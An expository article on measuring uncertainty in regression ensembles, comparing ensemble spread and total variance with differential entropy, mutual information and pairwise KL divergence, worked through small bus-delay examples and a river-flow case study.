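# Entropy and ensemble spread as measures of uncertainty in regression

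## What an ensemble of regression models outputs

Regression models predict numbers, such as the price of a house or tomorrow's temperature. Many return only the number, but others return a probability distribution over the possible values. Practitioners often train several models of the second kind for the same task and keep all of their outputs. The group of models is called an ensemble, and each model in it is a member. An ensemble's output holds more information than one number can, but most uses of uncertainty need a single number per prediction so that predictions can be ranked. Two families of measures provide this number. The first is based on ensemble spread, which is the standard deviation of the members' predicted means. The second is based on differential entropy, which is higher when a distribution spreads its probability more thinly over the possible values. The two families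 often, but not always, rank predictions the same way.

### One network, one distribution

The distribution that a model outputs for one input is its predictive distribution. The usual choice in regression is a Gaussian, the bell curve, because two numbers fix it completely: a mean μ and a variance σ². Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out a recipe that much later work follows. The last layer of a neural network gets two outputs instead of one. The first is the mean. The second passes through a function that keeps it positive and serves as the variance. Training then minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one training example with true value y is, up to a constant,

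½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

If the predicted mean is off by 2, a predicted variance of 1 gives a loss of 0 + 2 = 2. A variance of 4 gives about 0.69 + 0.5 = 1.19, and a variance of 16 gives about 1.39 + 0.13 = 1.51. The loss is lowest at a variance of 4, which is the squared error. Over many examples with similar inputs, training therefore pulls the predicted variance towards their average squared error. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) points out that this requires no uncertainty labels, because the variance is learned from the ordinary targets. The negative log-likelihood is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution, so overstating or understating the noise does not reduce the expected loss.

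All of this holds near the training data, but further away the loss does not constrain the second output. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) fitted a small network to noisy points from a sine curve and found that the predicted variance collapsed away from the data. When they had the network output μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead of μ and σ², training was steadier and the variance stayed roughly constant away from the data. This is an improvement, but a constant variance still doesn't indicate that an input is unfamiliar.

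### Several networks

A deep ensemble addresses this gap by using M networks of the same design, each with its own random starting weights and random ordering of the examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended M = 5 and gave every member the full training set. The older practice of giving each member a random resample made performance worse in their experiments; such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Networks with different starting weights tend to settle on different solutions, according to research that Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) review in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. Their outputs can therefore agree where data constrain them and diverge where data are missing. Training, storing and running M networks takes M times the resources needed for one.

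For one input, then, a deep ensemble outputs M pairs, (μ₁, σ₁²) up to (μ_M, σ_M²). Averaging the M Gaussian densities with equal weights gives the mixture,

p(y) = (1/M) Σₘ N(y; μₘ, σₘ²),

where N(y; μ, σ²) is the Gaussian density at y. The mixture's mean is the average of the members' means. Its shape need not be Gaussian, and two members whose means lie far apart produce a curve with two peaks.

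The same M pairs can also be treated as a sample from a distribution over Gaussians, with each member giving one draw, as in *Regression Prior Networks* (Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues, 2020). Other methods also provide such a distribution. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single trained network repeatedly at prediction time, switching off random units on each run so that the outputs differ. Evidential regression trains one network to output the parameters of a distribution over means and variances directly. Most of the measures that apply to an ensemble also apply to these methods.

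### Noise and ignorance

Suppose a model predicts how long a bus journey takes from the hour of departure, and is trained on a year of weekday records from six in the morning until midnight. Buses that leave at eight take different times on different days because of traffic lights, roadworks and passengers who are slow to pay. This variation is aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the target that more training data would help estimate but would not reduce. It can depend on the input, and is probably larger at eight in the morning than at eleven at night.

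The training data has no records of buses at three in the morning, so the model's prediction for that hour is uncertain even if the streets are empty and the journey time is almost the same every night. This uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from not knowing the right model, and a few weeks of night-time records would reduce it. Predicting for that hour is also a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

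In a deep ensemble, the members' own variances estimate aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between members estimate epistemic uncertainty. The division between the two depends on the choice of inputs. If the bus model also receives a rainfall reading, some of what looked like noise becomes predictable. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call this division a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

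The differences between members are also only a proxy for ignorance. Five networks with the same design and the same data can make the same mistake, and if their outputs agree, no formula applied to those outputs can recover the ignorance they share. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports something similar in networks that take graphs as input. The epistemic part of the ensembles' uncertainty fell to nearly zero on both regression and classification datasets, while the aleatoric part stayed relatively large. The ensembles improved the negative log-likelihood somewhat, almost entirely because their predictions were more accurate.

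### From many outputs to one number

*An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes representing uncertainty from quantifying it. Representing uncertainty means producing an object that contains it, here the M pairs of means and variances. Quantifying uncertainty means computing a number from that object. The software package *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two, with one stage that produces the representation and a later stage that turns it into a score for total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. The choice of ensemble and the choice of measure are largely independent, since almost any measure that works on a set of member outputs can be applied to any ensemble. A fair comparison of two measures therefore uses the same ensemble for both and changes only the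 formula.

Uncertainty values can be tested for their order or their size. A test of order checks whether inputs with higher uncertainty have larger errors or are less like the training data. Multiplying every value by a hundred, or taking logarithms of positive values, does not change the outcome. Order is enough for a dispatcher deciding which predictions to check by hand, but a passenger with a train to catch needs the size to be right. If the model predicts a journey time of 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 4, the errors on comparable journeys should typically be about 4 minutes. If they are nearer 10, the measure is wrong even when its ranking is perfect. Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration.

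### The tests

**Selective prediction** means keeping the predictions with the lowest uncertainty and withholding the rest. A rejection curve plots the remaining error against the share withheld, and it falls fast when the uncertainty measure is good. For example, four predictions with squared errors of 10, 4, 1 and 1 have an average squared error of 4. The table shows how this average changes as more predictions are withheld, with each withheld prediction counted as having no error. It compares a perfect ordering, a measure that wrongly withholds the error of 4 before the error of 10, and random rejection.

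| Predictions withheld | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ordering | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Measure with one swap | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Random rejection (expected) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The prediction rejection ratio summarizes the curve in one number. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) defines it as the area between the random curve and the measure's curve, divided by the area between the random curve and the perfect one. With straight lines between the points above, the areas are 0.5625 and 0.9375, so the ratio is 0.6. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for random rejection, and a negative ratio means that rejecting by the measure tends to keep the worst predictions.

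The ratio also requires a choice of error. Fishkov and colleagues use squared error, which lets a few very bad predictions dominate the ratio. Their curves run only from keeping half of the predictions to keeping all of them. They also reverse the convention above and report the ratio so that lower values, such as 0.3, are better.

**Detection of shifted inputs** tests whether uncertainty is higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. The experimenter computes the uncertainty of inputs like the training data and of inputs from elsewhere. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen shifted input has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. For example, if three familiar inputs have uncertainties 1, 2 and 4 and two shifted inputs have 3 and 5, the shifted input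 has the higher uncertainty in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Assigning uncertainties at random gives 0.5 on average. The calculation doesn't use the true targets, so a measure can score well by giving high uncertainty to inputs on which the model would have predicted well.

In image classification experiments, Hofman and colleagues found that a single network was highly competitive at selective prediction, where they ranked images by total uncertainty. A deep ensemble clearly beat it at detecting images far from the training data, where they ranked by epistemic uncertainty. Much of the prediction error on ordinary data comes from noise, and a single network can learn how much noise to expect, but it is harder to tell from its output whether an input is unfamiliar.

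**Active learning** uses a model's uncertainty to choose its training data. Training starts with a few labelled examples, the model's uncertainty determines which others to label, and the process repeats with the larger set. The learning curve shows the error or negative log-likelihood after each round, usually next to the curve for random choice. *CAAL* (2026) applies active learning to atmospheric regression, with an ensemble of networks that each output a mean and a variance. Epistemic uncertainty matters most in active learning. A bus company that bought records wherever total uncertainty was highest might keep buying rush-hour journeys, even though its model has no data on the three o'clock bus.

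Active learning can depend on the size of the uncertainties as well as their ranking. Fishkov and colleagues draw new examples at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the uncertainty, to avoid batches of near-duplicates. An input with uncertainty 3 is then about seven times as likely to be drawn first as an input with uncertainty 1. Multiplying both values by ten raises that factor to hundreds of millions, although the ranking stays the same.

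### Three small ensembles

Three ensembles with two members each are enough to distinguish the measures. In these examples, the target is how many minutes late a bus is, with negative values for an early bus, and N(μ, σ²) denotes a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ².

| Ensemble | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| A | N(0, 1): mean 0, standard deviation 1 | N(2, 1): mean 2, standard deviation 1 |
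| B | N(1, 0.25): mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | N(1, 4): mean 1, standard deviation 2 |
| C | N(−3, 0.01): mean −3, standard deviation 0.1 | N(3, 0.01): mean 3, standard deviation 0.1 |

In A, the members predict the same noise, but their predicted means differ by two minutes. In B, both predict that the bus will be one minute late, but one predicts four times as much noise as the other. In C, one member predicts that the bus will be three minutes early and the other that it will be three minutes late, each with a standard deviation of six seconds. The mean of C's mixture is 0, an on-time bus, which is thirty standard deviations from either member's predicted mean.

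C's two forecasts are six minutes apart, so someone waiting at the stop would probably call it the most uncertain of the three. But C also puts nearly all of its probability in two narrow windows, while A and B leave several minutes open. B's members predict the same expected arrival time but differ on how reliable the bus is, so they cannot both be right.

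## Ensemble spread and what it leaves out

Ensemble spread depends only on the members' predicted means. If μ̄ is the average of the M means at one input, the spread is

s = √( (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)² ),

and its square, s², is the spread variance. Ensemble A has means of 0 and 2, each one minute from their average, so its spread is 1 minute. C's means lie three minutes either side of 0, which gives a spread of 3. B's spread is 0 because its members predict the same mean, although they disagree about the noise.

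### The law of total variance

The variance of the mixture includes the predicted noise as well. The variance of any distribution is the average of y² minus the square of the average of y. For member m, the average of y² is σₘ² + μₘ². The mixture weights all members equally, so its average of y² is (1/M) Σₘ (σₘ² + μₘ²), and its mean is μ̄. Subtracting μ̄² gives

total variance = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + [ (1/M) Σₘ μₘ² − μ̄² ].

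The term in square brackets is the spread variance multiplied out, so the total variance is the average member variance plus the spread variance. This is the law of total variance applied to an ensemble. The derivation doesn't use the Gaussian shape, so the result holds for any members with finite variances. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) used the same law to separate epistemic uncertainty (the variance of the predicted means) from aleatoric uncertainty (the average predicted variance).

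| Ensemble | Spread | Spread variance | Average member variance | Total variance | Square root of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2.125 | 2.125 | 1.46 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 0.01 | 9.01 | 3.00 |

C comes first on both measures. A has more spread than B, but B has slightly more total variance.

In published papers, "ensemble standard deviation" can mean either the spread or the square root of the total variance. For C the two are nearly equal, but for B the first is 0 and the second is 1.46. "Spread" also has more than one meaning. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, use it for either a standard deviation or a variance. Gong, Killick and Hirons (2026), in *An ensemble prediction method for forecasting sap flux density and water-use*, mention the average absolute deviation as another option. Some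 authors divide by M − 1 instead of M, which doubles the spread variance of a two-member ensemble. From here on, "spread" means the standard deviation of the predicted means, with divisor M unless stated otherwise, and "total variance" means the variance of the mixture.

### The ambiguity identity

An exact identity links the spread to the members' errors. If the true value is y, the error of member m is

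y − μₘ = (y − μ̄) − (μₘ − μ̄).

Squaring the right-hand side gives (y − μ̄)², (μₘ − μ̄)² and a cross term, −2(y − μ̄)(μₘ − μ̄). The deviations μₘ − μ̄ average to zero over the members, so the cross term disappears from the average, leaving

(1/M) Σₘ (y − μₘ)² = (y − μ̄)² + s².

The average squared error of the members equals the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the spread variance, so the ensemble mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average. Krogh and Vedelsby published this in 1994 as the ambiguity decomposition. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) complain that people often cite it as the reason all ensembles work, although this form applies only to squared error and averaged predictions.

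If the bus in example A is 3 minutes late, the members' errors are 3 and 1, and their average squared error is 5. The ensemble mean is off by 2, so its squared error is 4, and the remaining 1 is the spread variance. If the bus is 11 minutes late, the members' average squared error is 101 and the ensemble mean's squared error is 100, so the difference is still 1.

### Errors that the members share

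The eight extra minutes could come from roadworks that began after the training data ended, in which case both members' predictions would be too low by the same amount. Adding a constant to every member's prediction adds the same constant to μ̄ and leaves every deviation μₘ − μ̄ unchanged, so a shared error can be arbitrarily large without affecting the spread.

Ensemble members may also respond to the same flaw by different amounts. *When precision exceeds fidelity* (2026), which concerns inference from imperfect simulators, separates the average response from the differences between members. The average response shifts the ensemble mean without affecting the spread, while the differences increase the spread. The spread can therefore reflect part of a shared flaw's effect, but the spread alone doesn't show how much is missing.

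Ensemble members also share errors when the networks are too simple for the function they are meant to learn. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a physics regression study, reports a bias of this kind that persisted in an ensemble. Only more expressive networks reduced it significantly.

When the members make the same error on the training data, their predicted variances can include it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) showed this in *Position* with a synthetic function that oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and changes slowly on the right, where there is a lot. They trained a deep ensemble whose regularisation, a constraint that favours simpler functions, kept the members from learning the oscillations. On the left, the spread stayed low and the predicted noise was far above the true noise, because the training loss fits the variance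 to squared errors whatever their cause. The total variance may then be about right even though its split into aleatoric and epistemic parts is wrong. The new roadworks affect neither part, because they are not in the training data.

A deep ensemble also leaves out some of the variation between possible models, because its members share one training set. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) note in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* that, averaged over possible training sets, its spread variance is therefore at most what it would be if the training set varied as well.

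### The same identity for log loss

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses a counterpart of the ambiguity identity for log loss, the negative log-likelihood. Language models predict a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The paper combines several models by averaging their log probabilities and rescaling the result so that the probabilities sum to one. The members' average loss then equals the loss of this pooled prediction plus a disagreement term that depends only on the predictions. That term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pooled prediction to each member, which measures how far apart the distributions are.

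For Gaussian members with the same variance σ², the pooled prediction is a Gaussian with mean μ̄ and variance σ². The disagreement term is then s²/(2σ²), which is 0.5 for A, and the full equation is the ambiguity identity divided by 2σ².

Some log loss is unavoidable because the next token is partly random. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues subtract an estimate of this loss from the ensemble members' average loss. They divide the remainder into the members' disagreement, which the spread shows, and the excess loss of the pooled prediction, which it does not show. The excess loss includes errors that all members share. Both parts shrank as models grew, but the excess loss shrank faster, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the avoidable loss. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on the estimate of the unavoidable loss, but a second estimate gave a similar trend.

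### The spread-skill ratio

Shared error becomes measurable once the true values are known. Weather forecasters check for it with the spread-skill ratio. A weather ensemble contains M forecasts of the same quantity, and in a reliable ensemble the real weather behaves like one more member. In the simplest case, the forecasts and the real value are independent draws with variance v around the same centre. The real value then deviates from the centre with variance v, and the average of the M forecasts deviates with variance v/M. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is the sum of the two, v(M + 1)/M. The ratio compares the estimated and actual sizes of the error:

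spread-skill ratio = √( (M + 1)/M × average ensemble variance ) / root mean squared error of the ensemble mean.

The ensemble variance here uses the divisor M − 1, which makes it an unbiased estimate of v. Both averages are over many forecasts. A ratio below 1 means the ensemble has too little spread for its actual errors. At a ratio of 0.5, typical errors are twice as large as the spread implies. A ratio above 1 means the ensemble has too much spread.

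*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports ratios for six weather variables. They ranged from 0.43 to 0.68 at the start of the forecast, when the system is still estimating the current weather, and from 0.91 to 1.10 one day ahead. In *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning* (2026), an ensemble of 20 climate simulations had a ratio of 1.077, which means its spread was slightly too large.

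The ratio doesn't identify the cause of a mismatch. A forecast that is always two degrees too warm can have a low ratio even if its spread matches the day-to-day errors. Dirkson and Buehner also proved that a ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee reliability, even without such a bias. The forecasts may vary too much or too little over the season as a whole, and other faults can offset the effect on the ratio. Adjusting the spread until the ratio looks right can then make the forecasts worse.

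Averages can also hide failures in rare conditions. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) checked how often the real temperature or rainfall fell inside the ensemble ranges of three leading weather models that rely wholly or partly on AI. The ranges were too narrow in most cases, and they missed the real value more often on days when it was above the 95th percentile for the place and date.

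Each member of a weather ensemble is a possible outcome, so the ensemble's spread includes the random variation in the weather. In a regression ensemble, the spread of the predicted means leaves out the noise in the data. If every member predicts the correct mean, the spread is zero but the errors are not, so the ratio of spread to error is 0 even though the ensemble has learned everything it could about the mean. Using the total variance instead of the spread variance avoids this problem if each member also predicts the noise.

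### River flow in western Canada

Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, tested both the order and the size of ensemble spread in predictions of river flow. Their data covers 269 catchments (areas that drain into a river) in western Canada, all on rivers without dams or other regulation. The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time. It predicts daily flow from the past year's rainfall and temperature and from fixed properties of the catchment such as area, slope and glacier cover. They trained it on data from 1980–2005, validated it on 2006–2012 and tested it on about 878,000 daily observations from 2013–2022.

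The ensemble's ten networks differ in the same random ways as the members of a deep ensemble, but each predicts flow without a variance, so the spread of their predictions is the only measure of uncertainty. The predictions are good, with a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the long-term average.

To measure the size of the spread, Gallant and Wilson divided the standard deviation of the errors by the spread, with the same correction for a finite ensemble as above. The result is the inverse of a spread-skill ratio, so a value of 4 means errors are four times as large as the spread implies. They first subtracted each group's average error so that a constant bias within the group would not count. The table shows the results for tenths of the flow distribution within each catchment, grouped by observed flow and then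 by predicted flow. Average errors are observed minus predicted flow, in millimetres per day.

| Tenth of flow | Error ÷ spread, by observed flow | Average error | Error ÷ spread, by predicted flow | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.00 | −0.096 | 2.10 | −0.010 |
| 2nd | 1.97 | −0.086 | 2.85 | −0.018 |
| 3rd | 2.16 | −0.101 | 2.53 | −0.023 |
| 4th | 2.16 | −0.117 | 2.65 | −0.028 |
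| 5th | 2.23 | −0.160 | 3.26 | −0.031 |
| 6th | 2.16 | −0.172 | 3.52 | −0.031 |
| 7th | 2.20 | −0.174 | 4.00 | −0.007 |
| 8th | 2.34 | −0.168 | 4.05 | −0.023 |
| 9th | 2.27 | −0.083 | 4.37 | +0.072 |
| Highest | 5.76 | +1.304 | 4.27 | +0.250 |

The two groupings differ because days the model underpredicted are more likely to fall in the highest tenth of observed flow. Grouping by predicted flow avoids this selection, so it is the fairer test. With that grouping, the mismatch still rises from about 2 at low flows to more than 4 at high flows.

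The mismatch was larger still at the extremes. Errors were 10.4 times as large as the spread implied on days when the observed flow exceeded the 99th percentile of the training years, and 17.9 times as large on the 603 days when it exceeded the catchment's training maximum. These groups are defined by observed flow, so the selection problem affects them too. Flow measurements are also less reliable during floods, because hydrologists have to extrapolate the curve that converts water level into flow. Measurement error and other noise add to the prediction errors but not to the spread, so even the factor of 2 at ordinary flows is not entirely due to the models. But the researchers argue that measurement error, typically 10–20% at high flows, can't by itself explain why the mismatch grows so rapidly.

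Multiplying every spread by the same number would not fix this. Gong and colleagues use a constant factor to turn spread into an error estimate for water use by trees. This works if errors grow in proportion to spread. In the river data, errors grew roughly as the spread to the power 1.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.20 to 1.41. When the spread doubled, errors became about 2.5 times as large, so a factor chosen for ordinary flows would still be too small for floods.

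The spread ranked the errors much better than it estimated their size. Gallant and Wilson tested the ranking with sparsification, a form of selective prediction. The area between the error curve for spread and the curve for a perfect ranking was 0.071. The next table gives the root mean squared error of the remaining predictions as a percentage of its original value.

| Days removed | By spread | By predicted flow | Perfect ordering | At random |
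|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of all days | 29% | 35% | 14% | 100% |
| 50% of all days | 7.5% | 8.5% | 2.5% | 100% |
| 10% of days in the highest tenth of observed flow | 61% | 67% | 21% | 100% |

Predicted flow did nearly as well as spread, even though it isn't a measure of uncertainty. Large flows tend to have large errors, so much of the apparent success of spread may come from it rising with predicted flow. Spread was somewhat better in every row, but without this comparison it would have looked more informative than it was.

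Good ordering in a catchment did not indicate that its spread was the right size. In all 269 catchments, errors were larger than the spread implied, and the mismatch tended to be slightly worse where the ordering was better. In the tenth of catchments with the best ordering, the median mismatch was a factor of 3.45.

Adding a predicted variance to each member doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Tolloso and colleagues trained ten-member ensembles to predict a molecule's energy and a variance, using lower-energy arrangements of the atoms for training and higher-energy ones for testing. The total variance ranked the errors better on the higher-energy arrangements than on lower-energy ones, partly because the higher-energy errors were larger and easier to tell apart. But it underestimated their size more severely, and the calibration error rose about fourfold or sevenfold, depending on the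 training method. A correction fitted on lower-energy arrangements did not fix this.

The law of total variance and the ambiguity identity together locate the fault. Subtracting one from the other gives

total variance − (y − μ̄)² = [ average member variance − average squared error of the members ] + 2s².

If each member's variance matched its own squared error, the term in square brackets would be zero, and the total variance would be too large by twice the spread variance. The total variance can be too small only if the members underestimate their own errors. Tolloso and colleagues suggest that the predicted variances shrink with the training errors as the networks fit the data, and stay small on new arrangements even though the errors there have not shrunk.

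## Differential entropy and mutual information

Variance depends on distance. Moving probability further from the mean raises the variance, even if that probability stays tightly packed. Differential entropy depends only on the packing. For a density p it is

h(p) = −∫ p(y) log p(y) dy,

the average of −log p(y) over values y that follow p. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has density 1/w throughout, so its entropy is log w. Cutting the interval in half and moving the halves an hour apart raises the variance enormously but leaves the entropy at log w, because the density is still 1/w wherever it isn't zero.

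For a Gaussian, −log p(y) is

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

The squared deviation averages σ², so the second term averages ½, which equals ½ log e. Adding the two terms gives

h = ½ log(2πeσ²).

A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 has a differential entropy of about 1.42 nats, and each doubling of the standard deviation adds log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The entropy doesn't depend on the mean. It is the expected value of −log p(y), which is also the negative log-likelihood with its constant included, so it equals the expected loss of a forecast whose predicted distribution matches the true one.

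### Splitting the entropy of the mixture

The mixture of an ensemble has an entropy, and so does each member. The mixture entropy serves as a measure of total uncertainty, and the average of the members' own entropies, the mean member entropy, as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The difference between them is the mutual information, which serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty:

mixture entropy = mean member entropy + mutual information.

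Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) derived this split from a problem in active learning in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*. A year later, Depeweg and colleagues presented it alongside the split from the law of total variance, as two ways of dividing the uncertainty in the same predictive distribution. Their models have a probability distribution over network weights. An ensemble replaces that distribution with M equally weighted members.

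The definition as a difference doesn't show why mutual information should measure disagreement. Write pₘ for member m's density and p̄ for the mixture. Because p̄ is the average of the pₘ, the mixture entropy −∫ p̄ log p̄ equals the average over members of −∫ pₘ log p̄. Subtracting the mean member entropy leaves

mutual information = (1/M) Σₘ ∫ pₘ(y) log( pₘ(y) / p̄(y) ) dy = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄).

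Here KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra expected log loss from forecasting q instead of p when the target follows p. It is never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1 implies that −KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p log(q/p) is at most ∫ (q − p) = 0. Mutual information is the average divergence from each member to the mixture, and it is zero only if all members output the same distribution. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) uses this form.

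For Gaussian members, the mean member entropy is ½ log(2πe) plus the average of log σₘ. The mixture entropy has no closed-form formula, so the values below come from numerical integration. All values are in nats.

| Ensemble | Mean member entropy | Mixture entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: N(0, 1) and N(2, 1) | 1.42 | 1.76 | 0.34 |
| B: N(1, 0.25) and N(1, 4) | 1.42 | 1.67 | 0.25 |
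| C: N(−3, 0.01) and N(3, 0.01) | −0.88 | −0.19 | 0.69 |

B has zero spread but positive mutual information, because its members disagree about the noise and so differ from the mixture. A and B have the same mean member entropy even though B's average member variance is more than twice A's. The mean member entropy depends on the average logarithm of the standard deviations, and the logarithms of B's 0.5 and 2 cancel. C has by far the largest total variance but the lowest mixture entropy, because nearly all of its probability lies in two narrow intervals.

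### Comparing members in pairs

The mixture is an odd reference point for C. It has two peaks, and no network that outputs a single Gaussian could produce it. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object to mutual information on these grounds. It treats the mixture as a stand-in for the true distribution, they argue, although under the model's own assumptions the truth is one of the members. They recommend comparing members with one another through the expected pairwise KL divergence,

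(1/M²) Σₘ Σₖ KL(pₘ ‖ pₖ).

The double sum runs over all ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself, which contributes zero. Both orders are necessary because KL(pₘ ‖ pₖ) and KL(pₖ ‖ pₘ) generally differ.

This average can never be smaller than the mutual information. For any reference density q, log(pₘ/q) is the sum of log(pₘ/p̄) and log(p̄/q). Averaging over y under pₘ and then over the members gives

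(1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ q) = mutual information + KL(p̄ ‖ q).

So the mixture is the reference with the smallest average divergence, and any other choice adds a penalty. Using each member in turn as q and averaging gives

expected pairwise KL divergence = mutual information + (1/M) Σₖ KL(p̄ ‖ pₖ).

The last term, known as reverse mutual information, cannot be negative, so the bound follows. Some implementations leave out the self-pairs and divide by M(M − 1). The result is still an upper bound, but it is M/(M − 1) times as large (double for two members), and the identity no longer holds exactly.

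Unlike mutual information, the pairwise measure has a closed form for Gaussians:

KL(pₘ ‖ pₖ) = ½ [ log(σₖ²/σₘ²) + (σₘ² + (μₘ − μₖ)²)/σₖ² − 1 ].

If all members have the same variance σ², only the squared difference between means remains. Its average over all ordered pairs is 2s², where s is the spread, so the expected pairwise KL divergence is s²/σ². That gives 1 for A and 900 for C.

For B, the two directions of the comparison give different values. If the delay follows the first member's forecast, which has a standard deviation of half a minute, using the second member's wider forecast adds 0.92 nats of loss. If the delay follows the second member's forecast, using the first member's adds 6.11 nats, because the first member's forecast assigns almost no probability to delays that happen often. Averaging these values with the two self-pairs, which are both zero, gives 1.76 nats. B therefore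 scores higher than A on the pairwise measure but lower on mutual information.

The asymmetry makes the pairwise measure sensitive to a single overconfident member. If the first member of B had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the expected pairwise KL divergence would rise from 1.76 to about 200, although both members would still predict the same arrival time. In classification, the divergence can be infinite when one member gives zero probability to a class that another allows. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, considered a single model, the mixture and every model in turn as references, and found that only the mixture guarantees a finite value. They report that the mixture often works well for neural networks, despite the objection.

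Schweighofer and colleagues gave some evidence for their 2023 proposal from image classification, where the outputs are class probabilities. They tested both epistemic measures on four kinds of ensemble, each with two sets of unusual images. The pairwise measure separated these from ordinary images better than mutual information in seven of the eight comparisons. For ensembles of complete, separately trained networks, the type closest to a deep ensemble, the two measures performed almost equally, with an AUROC of 0.718 against 0.717 on one set and 0.880 against 0.890 on the other.

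### Learning which member is right

In the active-learning problem that motivated the entropy split, mutual information is also the expected reduction in uncertainty about which ensemble member is right after observing the target. This interpretation assumes that one of the M members is right and that each is equally likely to be, so the uncertainty is log M nats before the observation. Observing the target then updates the members' probabilities through Bayes' rule.

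In A, a bus that arrives one minute early makes the first member 98% likely to be right. An arrival one minute late is equally likely under both members, so each remains 50% likely to be right. On average over the arrivals that the mixture predicts, uncertainty about which member is right falls from 0.693 nats to 0.356, and the difference of 0.337 is the mutual information. In B, an arrival three minutes from the shared mean nearly rules out the first member, so an observation is informative even though the predicted means agree.

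A noisy target can have high mixture entropy even when observing it would reveal little about the models. Depeweg and colleagues illustrated this with simulated data. They sampled 750 inputs around −4, 0 and 4, with gaps between these clusters, and let the noise vary with the input. They then estimated the mutual information and the entropy of the predictive distribution from samples of the network's output. The estimated mutual information was high in the gaps, but the estimated entropy did not distinguish the gaps from other regions.

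Mutual information reflects how hard a function is to learn as well as how scarce the data is. In a second simulation, an agent moves around a square and returns to the bottom edge whenever it crosses the top one. Data was scarcest in the bottom right corner, but the estimated mutual information was highest in the top right, where the sudden return makes the motion harder to learn.

### The ceiling at log M

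Mutual information cannot exceed log M, because an observation cannot remove more uncertainty about which member it came from than there was to begin with. The bound also has a direct proof. The mixture density p̄ is the average of the members' nonnegative densities, so p̄(y) ≥ pₘ(y)/M for every member and every y. The ratio pₘ(y)/p̄(y) is therefore at most M, and its logarithm is at most log M. Each KL(pₘ ‖ p̄) is an average of such logarithms, so it is at most log M, and so is the average over members, which is the mutual information.

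*Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances* (Kolchinsky and Tracey, 2017) gives the equivalent bounds on the mixture entropy. The mixture entropy is at least the mean member entropy and exceeds it by at most the entropy of the weights, which is log M when the M members are weighted equally. It reaches the lower bound when all members are identical. It approaches the upper bound as they move apart and reaches it when they don't overlap, so that each target value can have come from only one member.

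Gaussians always overlap slightly, so mutual information stays below the ceiling of 0.693 nats, but it approaches it quickly as the means move apart. For two members with equal variances, it is 0.34 nats when the means are two standard deviations apart, as in A, 0.63 at four, and 0.689 at six. C's means are sixty standard deviations apart. Moving the means from ±3 to ±30 increases the disagreement from six minutes to an hour, with the following effect.

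| Measure | C with means ±3 | C with means ±30 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 3 | 30 |
| Total variance | 9.01 | 900.01 |
| Mixture entropy | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Mutual information | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Expected pairwise KL divergence | 900 | 90,000 |

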